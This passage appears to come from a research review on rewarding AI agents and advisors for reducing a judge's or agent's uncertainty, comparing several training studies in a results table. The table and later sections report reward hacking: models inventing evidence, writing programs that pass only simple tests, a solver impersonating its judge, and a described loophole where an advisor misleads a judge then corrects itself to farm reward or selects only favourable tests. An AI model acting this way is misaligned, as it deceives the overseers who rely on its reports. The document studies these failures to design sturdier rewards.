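*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) trained a model to work out a user's type through conversation, such as which exercise plan suited them. It tested several rewards, including one based on entropy that didn't use the user's true type. This reward was the log of the number of possible types minus the entropy of the current prediction. With four types, a completely certain prediction gets 2 bits, whether it is right or wrong. In pairwise comparisons, all the rewards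 produced more personalized conversations than ordinary training. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the entropy reward led to confident wrong predictions.

### Rewarding what the evidence supports

A reward that checks an agent's belief against the truth can still penalize the agent for being reasonable. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an object hidden under one of four cups. The agent has found nothing under cups 1 and 3, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. If the object is under cup 4, the reward can be higher for guessing cup 4 than for correctly naming both cups as possible.

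How serious this is depends on the scoring rule. If the reward is the share of the agent's claims that are true, naming both cups always earns a half, and guessing earns either 1 or 0, which also averages a half. Under a log score, the careful agent always gets −1 bit, while an agent that claims to be certain gets zero half the time and an infinite penalty the other half. A proper score such as this therefore rewards caution more on average, but a lucky guess still scores higher than caution in any single case, which makes the training signal noisy.

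Sin and colleagues avoid this noise by rewarding agents according to what the evidence supports. Their training tasks run in a simulator that specifies how the evidence depends on the hidden answer, so it can calculate the correct posterior after every step. In the cup example, lifting another cup gets a reward of about zero, while guessing gets about −7 even if the guess is right. This training improved three models on all three benchmarks, while training on the final outcome made them worse on average.

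The agents improved mainly because they no longer answered while they still saw several possibilities. Their stated beliefs did not become consistently more accurate. A judge might also recognize that a question is open but give a verdict anyway, and a reward based only on the judge's beliefs wouldn't fix that.

| Reward in training | Needs ground truth? | Main result | Exploitation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
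| Human approval, predicted by a stand-in (Wen and colleagues) | No | Approval rose 6 to 14 points, accuracy hardly at all | Invented evidence, programs that passed only simple tests |
| Judge's votes, no critic (Kenton and colleagues) | No | 72.6% peak accuracy, then a decline | Solver impersonated the judge |
| Judge's votes, with a critic (Kenton and colleagues) | No | 74.7% peak accuracy, which lasted | Long critiques until word limits, then quibbling |
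| Correct final answer (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes | 77.3% peak accuracy | None reported |
| Judge's correct verdict (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes | Slow improvement | Not examined in detail |
| Reader's forecast (Band and colleagues) | Yes | Better calibration, similar or higher accuracy | None reported |
| Agent's belief in the secret word (Auzina and colleagues) | Yes | 33.7% of games won, against 24.4% | None reported, but a high weight harmed training |
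| Agent's belief in the answer after a search (*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning*) | Yes | 34.6% average accuracy, against 29.9% | None reported |
| Certainty about a user's type (*Curiosity Reward*) | No | More personalized conversations | Unknown |

The results can't be compared across rows because the tasks and models differ. None of these runs trained an advisor with a reward for reducing someone else's uncertainty that was calculated without the correct answer.

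### From an agent's beliefs to a judge's

Rewarding progress step by step should work for advisors as well as agents. In Twenty Questions, an agent that nearly found the word can still get credit for its good questions. Similarly, an advisor that found a flaw in one part of a contract could get credit before anyone had assessed the rest, if a trusted answer for that part was available.

The exact formula shouldn't be used unchanged for advisors, because Auzina and colleagues don't penalize falls in belief. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of the right answer. An advisor could lower this to 40% with a misleading point, then correct the point and return it to 80%. The advisor would earn λ log 2, or about 0.69λ, without making the judge any surer than before, and could repeat the trick. If falls counted too, the gains and losses would cancel, as they do in a market scoring rule. This loophole is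 much less dangerous in Twenty Questions, because the agent doesn't control the answers and is penalized for taking longer.

An agent that asks questions also has to choose each one before it knows the reply, much like the prosecutor who must commit to an investigation and report whatever it finds. Rewarding a fall in entropy encourages full disclosure under that kind of commitment, which may be why certainty about a user's type was a usable reward. A retrieval agent has more freedom, because it can word its searches to find support for an answer it already favours. An advisor that has seen all the evidence has even more freedom, because it can choose what to show after learning which answer each piece supports.

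A developer could use this difference by rewarding an advisor for proposing tests instead of presenting results. In the program example, the advisor would give an input and the output a correct program should return, before anyone had run the program on that input. Someone else would run the test and tell the judge the result. The advisor couldn't hide a failure, but if it had already identified inputs the program handles correctly, it could still propose only those.
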